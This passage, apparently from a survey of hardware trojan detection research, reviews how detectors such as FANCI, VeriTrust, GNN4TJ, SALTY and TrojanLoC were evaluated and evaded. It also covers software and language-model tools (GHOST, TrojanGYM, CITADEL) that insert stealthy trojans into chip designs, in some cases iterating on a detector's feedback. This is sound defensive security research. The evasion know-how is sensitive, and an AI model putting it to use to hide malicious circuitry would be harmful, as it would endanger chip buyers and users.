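FANCI and VeriTrust were both designed to solve this problem. Waksman argues that FANCI detects the circuits Sturton and colleagues found, because the inputs of a rare trigger have low control values. But Zhang, Yuan and Xu, three of VeriTrust's five developers, soon defeated both detectors. *DeTrust* (2014) presents their general method for redesigning a trojan so that it keeps its malicious behavior but no known detector flags it.

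The researchers tested FANCI on five circuits, each with one redesigned trojan. At the suggested threshold of 0.001, FANCI missed all five. They then raised the threshold until FANCI caught the trojans and recorded how many harmless signals it flagged.

| Host circuit | Gates | Trojan gates | False-alarm rate once FANCI catches the trojan |
|---|---|---|---|
| s15850 | 10,369 | 148 | 34.8% |
| s38417 | 24,370 | 148 | 34.2% |
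| s38584 | 21,066 | 148 | 30.8% |
| wb_conmax | 75,352 | 178 | 40.1% |
| OpenRISC processor | 143,172 | 184 | 44.1% |

An engineer would have to check about a third of the signals in the smaller circuits and nearly half in the processor. Two of the host circuits, s15850 and s38417, also appeared in Waksman's tests, where FANCI found every trojan with a false-alarm rate below 1 percent. The difference between less than 1 percent and about 34 percent therefore comes mainly from the trojans rather than the host circuits.

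To test UCI and VeriTrust, Zhang and colleagues redesigned ten known trojans and put them in the OpenRISC processor, keeping their original trigger conditions and harmful effects. Seven came from Trust-Hub and three from research papers, including work by King, Hicks and Sturton. After 12 test programs, none of the ten had been triggered, and neither detector flagged any part of them. With fewer than four test programs, the detectors flagged some of the trojans, along with far more harmless signals. Twelve programs are not many for a processor, but running more would only have shortened the lists of suspect signals.

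VeriTrust's proof did not prevent this failure because it covers only trojans whose triggers connect to the rest of the circuit in the ways the proof allows for. DeTrust produces trojans whose triggers connect differently. The attacker needs few gates to do this. The redesigned trojans had fewer than 200, compared with the 1,341 that King and colleagues had added to Leon3 for their password backdoor.

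DeTrust came out before COTD and did not test it. The same concern applies, though, because anyone can calculate a net's controllability and observability.

### How the defenders replied

FANCI's developers had already invited others to attack it. *A Red Team/Blue Team Assessment of Functional Analysis Methods* (Waksman, Rajendran and colleagues, 2014) describes a 2013 contest in which research groups from several continents tried to hide backdoors from FANCI. The groups knew how FANCI worked and could use any host circuit. Hidden backdoors earned up to five points if FANCI missed them, while backdoors that were often active earned one. The blue team had about three days to examine all the designs and spent roughly an hour on each after running FANCI.

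FANCI caught all the backdoors the report classes as stealthy but only a few of the frequently active ones. Waksman and colleagues consider this reasonable, since ordinary tests should find a backdoor that is often active. However, one team's trigger fired often but not always, and FANCI did not easily detect it.

The contest results are compatible with DeTrust, because the contest shows only that several teams with limited time failed to devise a stealthy backdoor that FANCI would miss. DeTrust shows that such backdoors exist, and the teams' failure matters little once a method for making them is public. The contest also did not measure how often FANCI would wrongly reject a whole design, because every design contained exactly one backdoor and the blue team knew this.

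Zhang and colleagues considered having FANCI and VeriTrust analyze larger sections of the circuit at once, which would expose some of the redesigned trojans. But the number of combinations grows exponentially with the size of each section, and false alarms would increase too. They suggest limiting this analysis to the most sensitive parts of a chip, such as its encryption module, and to the logic that can affect them. They admit that nobody has a reliable method for choosing those parts.

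Waksman meant FANCI to be used with other defenses. His thesis combines it with circuits that scramble incoming data so that a trigger cannot recognize its signal, and with monitors that look for malicious activity while the chip is running. An attack is harder because it has to get past all three, but the detection rate of the combination is unknown unless someone tests it against attackers who know about every layer.

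### What a fixed suite measures

Waksman writes that a defense must keep working even when attackers know exactly how it operates. Chips take years to develop and stay in use for decades, so attackers have time to study published detectors. FANCI's perfect score on his 18 test circuits does not show that it meets this standard, because the circuits' builders made them before anyone published FANCI's rule and were not trying to avoid it.

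Attackers can do more than read about a detector. As Zhang and colleagues point out, an attacker can run FANCI on a trojan before delivering it, because FANCI needs nothing except the design. With UCI and VeriTrust, the attacker has to guess which tests the customer will use. Waksman argues that FANCI's random sampling makes it unpredictable, but the sampling gives little protection. If an input's true control value is 0.1, the typical error of an estimate from 32,768 samples is

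√(0.1 × 0.9 / 32,768) ≈ 0.0017.

The signals in the redesigned trojans scored about 0.1, so random variation would practically never bring them below the threshold of 0.001.

DeTrust added a kind of trojan that FANCI, at its suggested threshold, missed in all five attempts, giving a measured success rate *d<sub>k</sub>* of zero in the weighted sum introduced earlier. If informed attackers all choose that kind, the overall detection rate falls to zero, even though every measurement on the old circuits is still correct. Those measurements remain useful for attackers who reuse a published trojan or do not know about the detector. Even for these attackers, a high score may reflect an easy benchmark, since Zhang and colleagues note that flagging code that a design's tests never reach is enough to catch many of the Trust-Hub trojans.

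Publishing a detector's rule affects its false-alarm rate less than its detection rate, because the designers of clean circuits have no reason to adapt to the rule. A false-alarm rate measured on one set of clean circuits should therefore still apply to similar ones. However, an attacker could raise the rate by adding harmless but suspicious-looking logic to overwhelm the engineers who check the flags. Waksman and colleagues had expected this tactic, but no team in the contest tried it.

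A more informative test would fix the detector's rule and threshold, give informed attackers time to respond, and then mix their circuits with clean ones. Researchers could report how many false alarms the detector must raise to catch the new trojans, as Zhang and colleagues did for FANCI. They could also report how much extra circuitry and effort the attackers needed. A detector still has some value if informed attackers can evade it only with a much larger trojan, because the extra gates give other detection methods more to find.

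## Detectors trained on the benchmark circuits

A learned detector gets its rule from examples, whereas UCI, FANCI, VeriTrust and COTD each apply a rule that a person wrote. Researchers collect circuits with every gate, or every design, labeled "trojan" or "clean", and a training program adjusts a model until its outputs match the labels as closely as possible. The model then scores unlabeled circuits.

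With this method, researchers don't have to guess what trojans look like. But the model can use any difference between the two labeled groups in its training data, including differences that come from the benchmark's builders or the host circuits. Its score on a benchmark therefore depends heavily on how closely the test circuits resemble the training circuits.

### Turning a circuit into numbers

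Many detectors calculate a fixed list of numerical features for each gate or wire and feed them to a model. Others turn the circuit into a graph and use a neural network to combine information about each point with information about its neighbors. More recent detectors pass the circuit's code to a language model as text.

*Third-Party Hardware IP Assurance against Trojans through Supervised Learning and Post-processing* (Gaikwad, Cruz and colleagues, 2021) describes twelve typical features of a wire, including the probability that it carries a 1, how hard it is to control and observe, how many wires feed it, and how many gates separate it from the nearest flip-flop, input and output. Software calculates the probabilities gate by gate, much as in the power analysis for the Trust-Hub netlists.

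The same trojan can have very different features in different hosts. Gaikwad and colleagues used a program to insert an eight-input trigger into the serial port RS232 and another into the larger circuit s38417. The wire that switches on the payload carries a 1 with probability 2 × 10<sup>−6</sup> in the serial port and 10<sup>−9</sup> in s38417. Its controllability for the value 1 is 43 in the serial port and 271 in s38417. A boundary that separates trojan wires from clean ones in one host may therefore misclassify wires in another.

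### GNN4TJ, a graph-based detector

Yasaei, Yu and Al Faruque published GNN4TJ, a detector for RTL code, in 2021. *Embracing Graph Neural Networks for Hardware Security* (2022) lists GNN4TJ's task as graph classification, so it gives one verdict on a whole design. *Hardware Trojan Detection using Graph Neural Networks* (Yasaei, Chen and colleagues, 2022) explains the method and extends it to netlists.

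Software first converts the code into a data-flow graph. Every signal, constant and operation becomes a node, and arrows show which values depend on which. In the altered line of the encryption block described earlier, the output depends on a choice, and the choice depends on the key, the encrypted result and a comparison. The comparison depends on the input and the attacker's number. Each node starts as a row of 300 numbers, all 0 except a single 1 that marks its type. The types include 28 for operations, and signals with common names, such as "clk" for the clock, have their own types.

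The neural network then updates all the rows together:

*X*<sub>new</sub> = σ(*D*<sup>−1/2</sup> *A* *D*<sup>−1/2</sup> *X* *W*).

*X* contains one row per node. *A* records which nodes are connected and connects each node to itself. *D* contains each node's number of connections and keeps nodes with many neighbors from dominating. *W* contains the weights that training adjusts, and σ is a simple function, such as one that replaces negative numbers with zero. Each node's new row is a weighted mixture of its own old row and those of its neighbors. GNN4TJ does this twice, so each final row reflects nodes up to two steps away.

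Next, the network scores the nodes and keeps the top 80 percent. It takes the largest number in each column to get a single row for the whole design, and a final layer turns this row into probabilities for "infected" and "clean".

Yasaei and colleagues started with 34 trojans in the Trust-Hub hosts AES, RS232 and the PIC microcontroller. They added standalone copies of the trojans, inserted some into two other encryption circuits, DES and RC5, and included more clean designs. This gave them 85 infected designs and 47 clean ones. For each test, they trained the model without one host's designs and then tested it on those designs. On RTL code, the detector averaged 97 percent recall and 92 percent precision. If these averages applied to the whole collection, it would wrongly flag about 7 of the 47 clean designs, or 15 percent.

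The model had probably trained on many of the test trojans, though not on the test hosts. The trojans in DES and RC5 came from the other hosts, so a model tested on DES had probably trained on the same trojans in those hosts. Yasaei and colleagues nevertheless describe the test as detecting unknown trojans. They found that the detector did better on AES, DES and RC5 than on RS232 and PIC. They attribute this to the first three all being encryption circuits, which meant the training data contained more designs like them.

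For netlists, recall was 84 percent and precision 91 percent. The researchers set the synthesis tool to keep logic that affects no output, because it would otherwise have deleted some of the trojans. The netlist test may therefore include trojans that ordinary synthesis would remove, a defect Krieg calls a lack of persistence.

### Three ways to separate test from training data

*Protocol effects on feature-based hardware-Trojan detection across Trust-Hub families* measures how much it helps a detector to have seen the host circuit in training. Hang Xiao and colleagues used 16 Trust-Hub netlists from five host families. They kept the circuits, features and models the same and changed only which gates they used for training and which for testing.

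| Host family | Netlists | Gates | Trojan gates |
|---|---|---|---|
| RS232 | 7 | 1,505 | 89 |
| s15850 | 1 | 2,182 | 26 |
| s35932 | 3 | 16,341 | 62 |
| s38417 | 3 | 16,058 | 71 |
| s38584 | 2 | 13,038 | 92 |
| Total | 16 | 49,124 | 340 |

The researchers calculated 36 features for each gate. Thirteen describe its connections, such as the number of other gates within two or three steps. Sixteen record its type, and seven describe how often its output and inputs change in a simulation. They trained a random forest, XGBoost and logistic regression, a simpler model that uses a weighted sum of the features.

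The pooled test mixed the gates of all 16 netlists and divided them into ten parts. Each part was used for testing after training on the other nine. Gates from one netlist, and even from one trojan, could therefore be in both the training and the test data. Another test held out one whole netlist at a time but kept its siblings, the other netlists with the same host, in the training data. The strictest test held out a whole host family.

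The main score is F1, which combines precision and recall:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

F1 is high only if precision and recall are both high. A detector with a recall of 0.9 and a precision of 0.1 has an F1 of 0.18. The researchers also report average precision, which summarizes precision over all thresholds and so measures how well a model ranks trojan gates above clean ones. They calculated each score for each of the five families and averaged the results, so the small serial ports count as much as the larger hosts.

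| Held-out data | Model | Recall | False-alarm rate | F1 | Average precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random gates | Random forest | 85.4% | 0.06% | 0.914 | 0.978 |
| Random gates | XGBoost | 93.7% | 0.11% | 0.946 | 0.976 |
| Random gates | Logistic regression | 94.3% | 8.74% | 0.286 | 0.778 |
| One netlist | Random forest | 57.4% | 0.11% | 0.636 | 0.851 |
| One netlist | XGBoost | 72.8% | 0.24% | 0.732 | 0.817 |
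| One netlist | Logistic regression | 79.1% | 9.77% | 0.227 | 0.663 |
| One host family | Random forest | 39.1% | 0.31% | 0.460 | 0.577 |
| One host family | XGBoost | 54.9% | 0.74% | 0.464 | 0.544 |
| One host family | Logistic regression | 69.2% | 6.13% | 0.246 | 0.609 |

The F1 of both tree-based models fell by about half between the pooled test and the family test. In the earlier example of a circuit with 10,000 gates, 20 of them in a trojan, the random forest would find 17 trojan gates and raise 6 false alarms at its pooled-test rates. At its rates with a whole family held out, it would find 8 trojan gates and raise 31 false alarms, so precision would fall from 74 to 20 percent. A lower threshold would find more trojan gates, but the drop in average precision shows that the model also ranks gates less accurately, which a new threshold would not change.

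The averages combine very different results from different families. The three models found between 92 and 100 percent of the trojan gates when s15850 was held out, but between 11 and 20 percent when s38584 was held out. For the serial ports, the random forest found 7 percent, XGBoost 29 percent and logistic regression 63 percent, although logistic regression raised many more false alarms overall.

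### Why familiar hosts raise the scores

The researchers attribute the gap to near-copies of the host circuits. Four of the families have more than one netlist, and all but two of their 46,628 clean gates share a name with a gate in another netlist in the same family. Gates that share a name may have different surroundings, but inserting a small trojan leaves most of the host unchanged. In the pooled test, a model can therefore score well on clean gates by recognizing logic that its training data labeled as clean. It can't do this with a buyer's suspect block unless it has trained on another version of the same block.

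The host is probably only one of the causes. Trojans in the same family often share parts, so holding out a family also removes similar trojans from the training data. It also shrinks the training data, by up to a third when the family is s35932. The experiment can't separate these effects, but all of them also arise when a detector is used on a block from a new vendor.

The models can also learn accidental clues. The netlists contain 30 half-adders, small circuits that add two bits, all in a trojan in one s38584 file. A model could find 30 of the 340 trojan gates by flagging every half-adder, although half-adders are common in legitimate designs. Removing this clue changed F1 by at most 0.016, so it doesn't explain the gap.

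The order of the three tests stayed the same for both tree-based models when the researchers changed the random numbers in the simulation or the training, and when they removed three netlists that had needed repairs or assumptions. Removing those netlists did lower the random forest's pooled F1 to 0.680. On new families, the random forest did better with only the 13 connection features, reaching an F1 of 0.544, than with all 36 features. With only the seven activity features, no F1 was above 0.23, probably because many clean gates, like trojan gates, rarely change.

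Five families are too few to estimate the size of the drop for other circuits. F1 fell in every family, but if a rise and a fall were equally likely, all five would change in the same direction with a probability of

2 × (1/2)<sup>5</sup> = 0.0625.

Therefore, even though this result is as consistent as possible, it is not statistically significant at the usual 5 percent level. The netlists also share one gate library, and none is of industrial size. The direction of the effect is still believable because its cause is visible in the files.

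*Explainability Methods for Hardware Trojan Detection* also used a random split of the gates for the XGBoost result described earlier, which amounts to an F1 of 0.568. It proposes justifying each verdict by showing the engineer the five most similar gates in the training data. On average, the verdicts agreed with these examples 96.5 percent of the time. But nearly all gates are clean, so most would match clean examples anyway, and some examples may be copies of the same gate from a sibling file.

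A pooled score can still be useful to a company checking new versions of a block it already knows. For a block from a new vendor, the score with a whole family held out is closer to what the company should expect.

### Detectors built for new hosts

Some researchers saw this problem earlier. Gaikwad and colleagues pointed out in 2021 that the training data for Hasegawa's support vector machine included the clean wires of the circuit under test, correctly labeled. In *SALTY*, Mahfuz, Gaikwad and colleagues (2025) list eight earlier detectors and conclude that six were trained on siblings of their test circuits.

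SALTY is a graph-based detector that labels individual wires. It describes each wire by the types of nearby gates and the connections between them. Mahfuz and colleagues tested it on 16 Trust-Hub netlists, each time keeping the tested circuit's whole host family out of the training data. On average, it found 98.5 percent of the trojan wires in a circuit and wrongly flagged 1.9 percent of the clean ones. It found every trojan wire in all eight serial ports. These results are far better than those of Xiao's team, and they suggest that a detector using a richer description of a wire's surroundings can work on new hosts.

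The average detection rate of 98.5 percent is probably too high, however, because the researchers appear to have chosen some settings by how well they worked on the test circuits. They compared three sizes for the neighborhood around each wire and adopted size 7, which gave 98.5 percent, compared with 70.5 percent for size 5 and 90.7 percent for size 10. Adding a step that corrects some of the network's answers raised the average from 93.3 to 98.5 percent. An engineer with a suspect block would have to choose these settings without knowing the right answers.

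The trojans may also be more alike than the hosts. Mahfuz and colleagues examined what the network relied on and found that trojan wires mostly lie among connected AND gates. The Trust-Hub builders used triggers of this kind in several hosts, so holding out one host family still leaves such triggers in the training data. An attacker could build the same trigger from other gates. When Sarihi and colleagues restructured circuits in this way, the detection rate of HW2VEC, another graph-based tool, fell sharply.

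Gaikwad and colleagues avoid unfamiliar hosts by training on the suspect block itself. Their system, VIPR, labels every wire in the block as clean, inserts many artificial trojans whose wires it labels "trojan", and trains a model on the result. If the block already contains a real trojan, its wires are mislabeled, but the researchers expect the far more numerous artificial trojans to outweigh this error. The trained model then classifies the wires in the original block. In the comparison by Mahfuz and colleagues, VIPR found an average of 91 percent of trojan wires in ten circuits, with a false-alarm rate of 0.6 percent. It found only half of the trojan wires in RS232-T1100. VIPR needs no clean designs from other sources, but it depends on the real trojan resembling the artificial ones.

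### Language models that read RTL code

A general-purpose language model can examine RTL code without any training on labeled circuits. *TrojanWhisper* (Faruque, Jamieson and colleagues, 2024) was an early test of this with GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Llama 3.1, all now outdated. The models' instructions listed typical signs of trojans, such as unusual comparisons and suspicious counters, which an earlier step had drawn from Trust-Hub examples.

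The test set had 14 infected designs based on three hosts: a 52-line memory controller, a 430-line serial port and a 768-line AES circuit. It included no clean designs. Public benchmarks may be in a language model's training data, so the researchers used infected designs that appeared online only after the models' cutoff dates. But the clean hosts came from public code collections and could have been in the training data.

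Faruque and colleagues also made an altered copy of each design. They replaced meaningful variable names with arbitrary letters, added redundant logic and restructured the control code without changing the circuit's function.

| Model | Trojans found, of 14 | False alarms | Trojans found after alteration | False alarms after alteration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 14 | 0 | 12 | 0 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 14 | 0 | 14 | 0 |
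| Llama 3.1 | 14 | 4 | 12 | 6 |

Gemini's result shows that it did not depend on names that gave the trojan away. All three models were worse at identifying the payload. Only 32 percent of the lines that GPT-4o labeled as payload were correct, and this fell to 20 percent in the altered designs. A model got credit for a detection if it identified either the trigger or the payload, so these mistakes did not lower its detection rate.

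The false alarms in the table are extra trojans that a model reported in designs that did contain one, so they don't show how often a model would raise a false alarm on a clean design. A model could do very well by always assuming there was one trojan and picking the most suspicious condition.

In *TrojanLoC*, Xiao, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained a detector on a much larger test set. They started with about 4,000 clean designs and had GPT-4.1 write four infected versions of each, one for each kind of harm: changed function, leaked information, denial of service and reduced performance. This produced more than 17,000 designs. Before training, a script removed comments about trojans and replaced revealing variable names.

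TrojanLoC passes the code through a language model further trained on hardware code. It averages the model's internal values across all pieces of the text into one long list, which a small neural network compresses to 128 numbers. XGBoost or a similar program then classifies the design as infected or not. The best versions reached an F1 of 0.99, while GNN4TJ classified only 27 percent of the same designs correctly.

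The researchers used 80 percent of the data for training and 20 percent for testing, and they do not mention keeping versions of the same host together. Under a random split, the chance that all four siblings of a test design are in the test set is 0.2<sup>4</sup>, or 0.16 percent, so almost every test design would have a sibling in the training data. For about 80 percent of the infected test designs, the training data would include the clean version, which is close to a trusted reference.

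The high share of infected designs also raises the F1 scores. About 80 percent of the designs have a trojan, so a detector that flagged every design would score 0.89. TrojanSAINT, an older graph-based detector in the comparison, scored 0.88. With a precision of 98 to 99 percent, TrojanLoC's best versions would wrongly flag roughly 4 to 8 percent of clean designs, which is a high rate if real trojans are rare.

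GPT-4o, which had no training on these designs, reached an F1 of 0.96 when the researchers asked it whether each one contained a trojan. This suggests that many of the trojans are easy to recognize, so TrojanLoC's high score need not come mainly from familiarity with the hosts. But all the test designs came from the same collection, and the same model wrote their trojans, so the experiment did not test detection of human-written trojans or of trojans in hosts from elsewhere.

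TrojanLoC also scores individual lines of code, which would help an engineer more than one label for the whole design. Its F1 for trojan lines was about 0.81 when it scored each line alone and up to 0.89 when it included neighboring lines. A trigger and its payload often occupy adjacent lines, and either can look harmless without the other.

### Known trojans in new netlists

A contest at the 2025 ICCAD conference tested whether detectors could find RTL trojans after synthesis had merged them into a netlist. Cadence, a maker of chip-design software, organized it and published the RTL code of ten trojans, eight from Trust-Hub and two based on industrial designs. Contestants also received 30 netlists with the answers: two for each trojan and ten clean ones. The final test used 60 other netlists, 40 infected and 20 clean. The infected ones contained the same ten types of trojan, sometimes with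 different constants or signal widths.

*Demystifying Gate-Level Localization of RTL Trojans* (Nader Tehrani, Davoodi and Topaloglu, 2026) compares two approaches on the contest's netlists. One uses BERT, an older and much smaller language model than GPT-4o. For each gate, software writes out the logic that feeds it, up to six levels back, and replaces all names with gate types. BERT then estimates whether the gate belongs to a trojan. The other, LoRD, uses rules that the researchers wrote by hand for the ten trojans. For example, to find a trojan that overwrites two bits of a signal, LoRD looks for a NOR gate that feeds exactly two OR gates.

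| Detector | Precision | Recall | F1 | Clean netlists judged correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 0.204 | 0.831 | 0.254 | Not tested |
| Top five contest teams, average | 0.861 | 0.915 | 0.886 | 70% |
| LoRD | 0.965 | 0.963 | 0.957 | 95% |

The first three scores are averages over the infected netlists. BERT found most of the trojan gates but flagged about four clean gates for every trojan gate it caught, even though the researchers had trained a separate model for each of four groups of trojans and ran only the matching one on each netlist. They attribute the poor result partly to the small amount of training data, so it is weak evidence about how larger language models would perform.

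LoRD's success shows that synthesis leaves recognizable traces of a trojan whose code is known. LoRD has no rules for trojans outside the ten types, so its success doesn't show whether they leave such traces too. Several rules also rely on names in the netlist to tell which wires belong to the same signal, so an attacker or a synthesis tool that scrambled the names could defeat them.

False alarms were a problem even in this favorable setting. The top five teams wrongly flagged 30 percent of the clean netlists. LoRD wrongly flagged one of 20, and every team had also flagged that one. With so few clean netlists, LoRD's actual false-alarm rate could be as high as 18 percent, at 90 percent confidence.

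## Benchmarks generated by software

Most of the tests described so far used a short list of handwritten trojans. A program can insert thousands of trojans into any host circuit and produce new ones for every test. *An Automated Configurable Trojan Insertion Framework for Dynamic Trust Benchmarks* (2018), which introduced the program TRIT, argues that a fixed list biases research because everyone knows where each trojan is and what triggers it. *Automatic Hardware Trojan Insertion using Machine Learning* (Cruz, Gaikwad and colleagues, 2022) adds that learned detectors need far more examples than Trust-Hub offers, and that a chip designer may want to test a detector on a particular design.

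A list of about a hundred trojans is also tiny compared with the number of possible ones. If a host has *m* rarely active nets and a trigger combines *q* of them, the number of possible triggers is

*m*! / (*q*! (*m* − *q*)!).

In *ATTRITION*, Gohil, Guo and colleagues (2022) counted 1,005 rare nets in a small processor at the threshold they chose. There are about 42 billion ways to choose four of these nets as a trigger, although many of the combinations can never occur.

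### Random choice among rare nets

The user gives TRIT a netlist and sets the type of trojan, how many nets feed its trigger, how many of those must be rare, and how rare they must be. TRIT lists the nets that qualify, picks some at random and checks that they can all take the required values at once. This check prevents impossible triggers, which Krieg found in most of the Trust-Hub netlists he tried.

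TRIT's developers tested COTD, which had scored perfectly on Trust-Hub netlists, on their own circuits and called its performance poor. COTD still flagged the trojans' signals, but false alarms in every circuit lowered its precision.

TRIT's triggers can fire, but its trojans are not plausible attacks. Krieg excluded the two TRIT entries on Trust-Hub from his audit because their payloads alter random signals in designs with no documented function. Good results on TRIT's circuits show that a detector can find extra, rarely active logic.

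### Programs that learn where to put a trojan

MIMIC, a program by Cruz and colleagues, creates new trojans modeled on existing ones. The user supplies sample trojans, a target netlist and a template for the new trojan. MIMIC calculates 14 features of each net, similar to the features that learned detectors use, and looks for nets in the target that resemble the nets used in the samples. Commercial test tools then remove "dead" trojans, whose triggers can never fire.

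To evaluate MIMIC, Cruz and colleagues sorted sample trojans into groups with similar features and had the program imitate one group at a time. In about 80 percent of cases, at least one of its five best candidates belonged to the group being imitated, compared with 6 percent when it chose nets without the learned models. They did not run a detector. Their samples came from a process much like TRIT's, so in this experiment MIMIC learned to imitate randomly placed trojans. It would need samples of real attackers' trojans to imitate those.

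*Trojan Playground* and *ATTRITION* use reinforcement learning, in which a program tries many actions and learns which ones earn the highest reward. *Trojan Playground* (Sarihi, Patooghy and colleagues, 2023) lets the user define the reward. In the paper's experiments, the reward rose steeply with the number of rare nets in a five-net trigger, and the program lost a point if a test generator could not find an input that activated the trojan. The program inserted more than 19,000 trojans into nine small circuits without memory, but only 125 had triggers made entirely of rare nets.

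"Rare" here meant the 5 percent of nets that were hardest to activate in each circuit, and in some circuits even these were easy to activate. In c432, the least active net took its rare value for 7 percent of random inputs, and 20,000 random inputs exposed 99 percent of the trojans. Sarihi and colleagues also built a detector that learns to produce test inputs, which found 90.5 percent of the trojans on average.

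ATTRITION uses reinforcement learning to find triggers that tests are unlikely to set off. The user chooses the host circuit and the size of the trigger, and a SAT solver confirms that each trigger can fire. Gohil and colleagues compared these trojans with randomly placed ones, using 100 of each in eight circuits of up to 193,141 gates. TARMAC, the best of the published test-generation methods they tried, triggered about 86 percent of the random trojans but only 25 percent of ATTRITION's. The inputs from all the methods together triggered 36 percent of ATTRITION's trojans.

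The hosts and the trigger size were the same in both groups, so the difference comes from the choice of nets. This is good evidence that random placement makes a detector look better than it would against a careful attacker.

### Trojans written by language models

A language model can write a new trojan in RTL code from a plain-language description, without a template or sample trojans. In *SENTAUR*, Bhandari, Sadhukhan and colleagues (2024) described a trigger and a harmful effect to GPT-4, then synthesized and simulated the resulting code. They also had GPT-4 rewrite the trigger of AES-T800. After synthesis, the new trigger still required the right four inputs, while the original did not.

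Many of SENTAUR's other triggers fire too often to stay hidden. One fires after 1,000 writes to a memory, and another for any address between 2,000 and 3,000. The new version of AES-T900, however, still waits for 2<sup>128</sup> encryptions. Bhandari and colleagues did not test a standard detector but instead showed 17 hand-written trojans to GPT-4 itself. It flagged suspicious logic in all of them, but the test included no clean designs.

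*Unleashing GHOST* (Faruque, Jamieson and colleagues, 2024) introduced GHOST, which uses a language model to insert trojans. The user supplies a clean design and picks one of three harms: changed function, leaked information or denial of service. The language model chooses the trigger and its location. The researchers tried three models on three host designs, for a total of 27 attempts. Of these, 24 compiled, 21 left the host's normal behavior intact, 15 contained a trojan that fired in hand-written tests, and 14 still worked after synthesis.

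HW2VEC missed nine of the 14 trojans and failed to finish within four hours on the other five, though Faruque and colleagues report that all 14 evaded it. The nine misses are weak evidence that the trojans are stealthy. Four of the 14 are triggered by a dedicated outside signal, which in the published example is a new, openly named input, and another enlarged its host by 41 percent. These also appear to be the 14 designs from *TrojanWhisper*, in which GPT-4o found every trojan.

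### A detector that shapes the next trojan

*TrojanGYM* (Sreekumar, Wang and colleagues, 2026) adds a detector to the process. The user again chooses a host and a type of harm. A language model inserts a trojan, and software checks that the design compiles and passes the host's tests. A graph-based detector then scores the design. If it flags the trojan, the model receives the result and tries again, with a limit of four attempts. This imitates an attacker who can run the defender's detector before delivering a design.

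The researchers tried all 64 combinations of four language models, four hosts and four types of harm. Eight trojans escaped detection on the first attempt, and 23, or 36 percent, had escaped by the fourth. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote 11 of the 23, succeeding in 68.75 percent of its 16 combinations, and the other three models wrote four each. Two of Claude's trojans had escaped on the first attempt, so it gained far more from the detector's feedback than the others did.

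Sreekumar and colleagues count the remaining 64 percent as detected, but this overstates the detector's success because about 40 percent of the combinations produced a design that did not compile or failed the host's tests. The detector caught roughly 15 of the about 38 valid designs, or 40 percent. It caught one of Claude's 12 valid designs.

The team also retrained GNN4TJ. The original was trained on 23 public designs, and the new version on 884 clean designs and 3,536 infected ones that GHOST had produced from them. According to the abstract, retraining raised the detection rate from 0 to 60 percent on the hardest TrojanGYM circuits, but according to the results section, the test used the 14 GHOST designs.

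| Detector | Trojans found, of 14 |
|---|---|
| Original GNN4TJ | 0 (5 tests ran out of time) |
| One retrained model | 0 |
| Four retrained models, one for each type of harm | 7 |

The figure of 60 percent leaves out the four trojans that change the host's function, and amounts to six out of ten. The four models together flag a design if any one of them does, which makes false alarms more likely too. Suppose each wrongly flagged 15 percent of clean designs, roughly the rate implied by GNN4TJ's earlier results. If their errors were independent, the group would wrongly flag

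1 − 0.85<sup>4</sup> ≈ 48 percent,

and finding half of the trojans would be hardly better than guessing. The actual rate may be much lower, but Sreekumar and colleagues do not report it.

### Trojans based on catalogued weaknesses

*CITADEL* (Thangellamudi, Saravanan and colleagues, 2026) starts from the Common Weakness Enumeration, a public catalog of software and hardware weaknesses. Its hardware entries include poor access control and unprotected communication paths. GPT-5 uses the catalog and a graph of how data flows through the design to rate how well each weakness fits. The user picks a weakness and a signal, and the model rewrites the module that contains the signal.

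The researchers produced 15 trojans, three in each of five designs: a memory, a memory controller, an AES circuit, a processor and a small system of several connected blocks. One of the AES trojans makes the circuit keep its previous input when a rare combination of values occurs, so it encrypts the wrong data.

All 15 compiled, fired in hand-written tests and behaved the same way after synthesis. The hosts also kept working normally in runs of 10,000, 50,000 and 100,000 random inputs. But if a trigger stays silent for 100,000 random inputs, we can be 90 percent confident only that it fires less than once in about 43,000 inputs. A trigger near that limit would probably fire in a run of a few hundred thousand inputs.

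Thangellamudi and colleagues write that their trojans consistently evade existing detectors. They report no test of any detector, so this is a prediction.

### How the checks compare with Krieg's four properties

The table shows how three of the language-model generators cover the properties that Krieg requires of a benchmark.

| Property | GHOST | TrojanGYM | CITADEL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness | Host's own tests, plus hand-written tests that fire the trojan | Host's own tests | Random inputs, plus hand-written tests that fire the trojan |
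| Maliciousness | User picks a harm | User picks a harm | User picks a weakness |
| Stealthiness | Trojan stays silent in the host's tests | Trojan stays silent in the host's tests; one detector's score | Trojan rarely fires for random inputs; no new connections or modules |
| Persistence | Simulation after synthesis | No check | Simulation after synthesis |

TrojanGYM's checks are the weakest, because they don't confirm that a trigger can fire or that the trojan survives synthesis. In the GHOST experiment, 21 designs compiled and left the host working, but only 14 contained a trojan that worked before and after synthesis. TrojanGYM used newer models, which may make fewer such mistakes, but some of its 23 designs that escaped detection may still contain trojans that do nothing, in which case calling them "clean" would be nearly correct.

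CITADEL comes closest to Krieg's standard. It bans new connections and modules, which avoids the defect he found in all 28 AES circuits. But its published example labels the trojan with a comment, which researchers would have to remove before testing a detector that reads code. None of the three generators checks whether an attacker would gain anything from the trojan. Making a circuit encrypt old data is harmful, but it is less obviously useful to an attacker than leaking a key.

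### Unfamiliar circuits or stealthier trojans

A learned detector may miss a generated trojan just because the circuit looks unlike its training data. Sreekumar and colleagues raise this objection to GHOST's results, and an experiment in *Trojan Playground* supports it. Sarihi and colleagues tested HW2VEC on their generated trojans, and the published confidence value implies a detection rate of about 87 percent. After they added 19 clean circuits to the training data, the rate fell to 48 percent. Both tests used the same trojans, so the fall is not evidence of how well the trojans are hidden.

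Poor training doesn't explain every miss, though. The single retrained version of GNN4TJ was trained on thousands of GHOST trojans and still found none of the 14. Poor training also can't explain ATTRITION's results, because TARMAC does not learn from labeled trojans. To separate the effects of poor training from those of stealth, researchers could retrain a detector on a generator's output, test it on new hosts from the same generator, and adjust its threshold to a fixed false-alarm rate. If the detector still missed some trojans, that would be stronger evidence that they are stealthy.

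A trojan that escapes one detector may be easy for another to catch. TrojanGYM's feedback comes from a graph-based detector, and its developers have not yet added methods that search for inputs to fire the trigger. ATTRITION's developers tried TARMAC on trojans from an earlier generator by Sarihi's group, which had selected nets that are hard to control and observe, and almost none escaped. In c6288, a circuit both groups used, 0.02 percent of the earlier trojans escaped TARMAC, compared with 41 percent of ATTRITION's.

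### Comparing scores across generators

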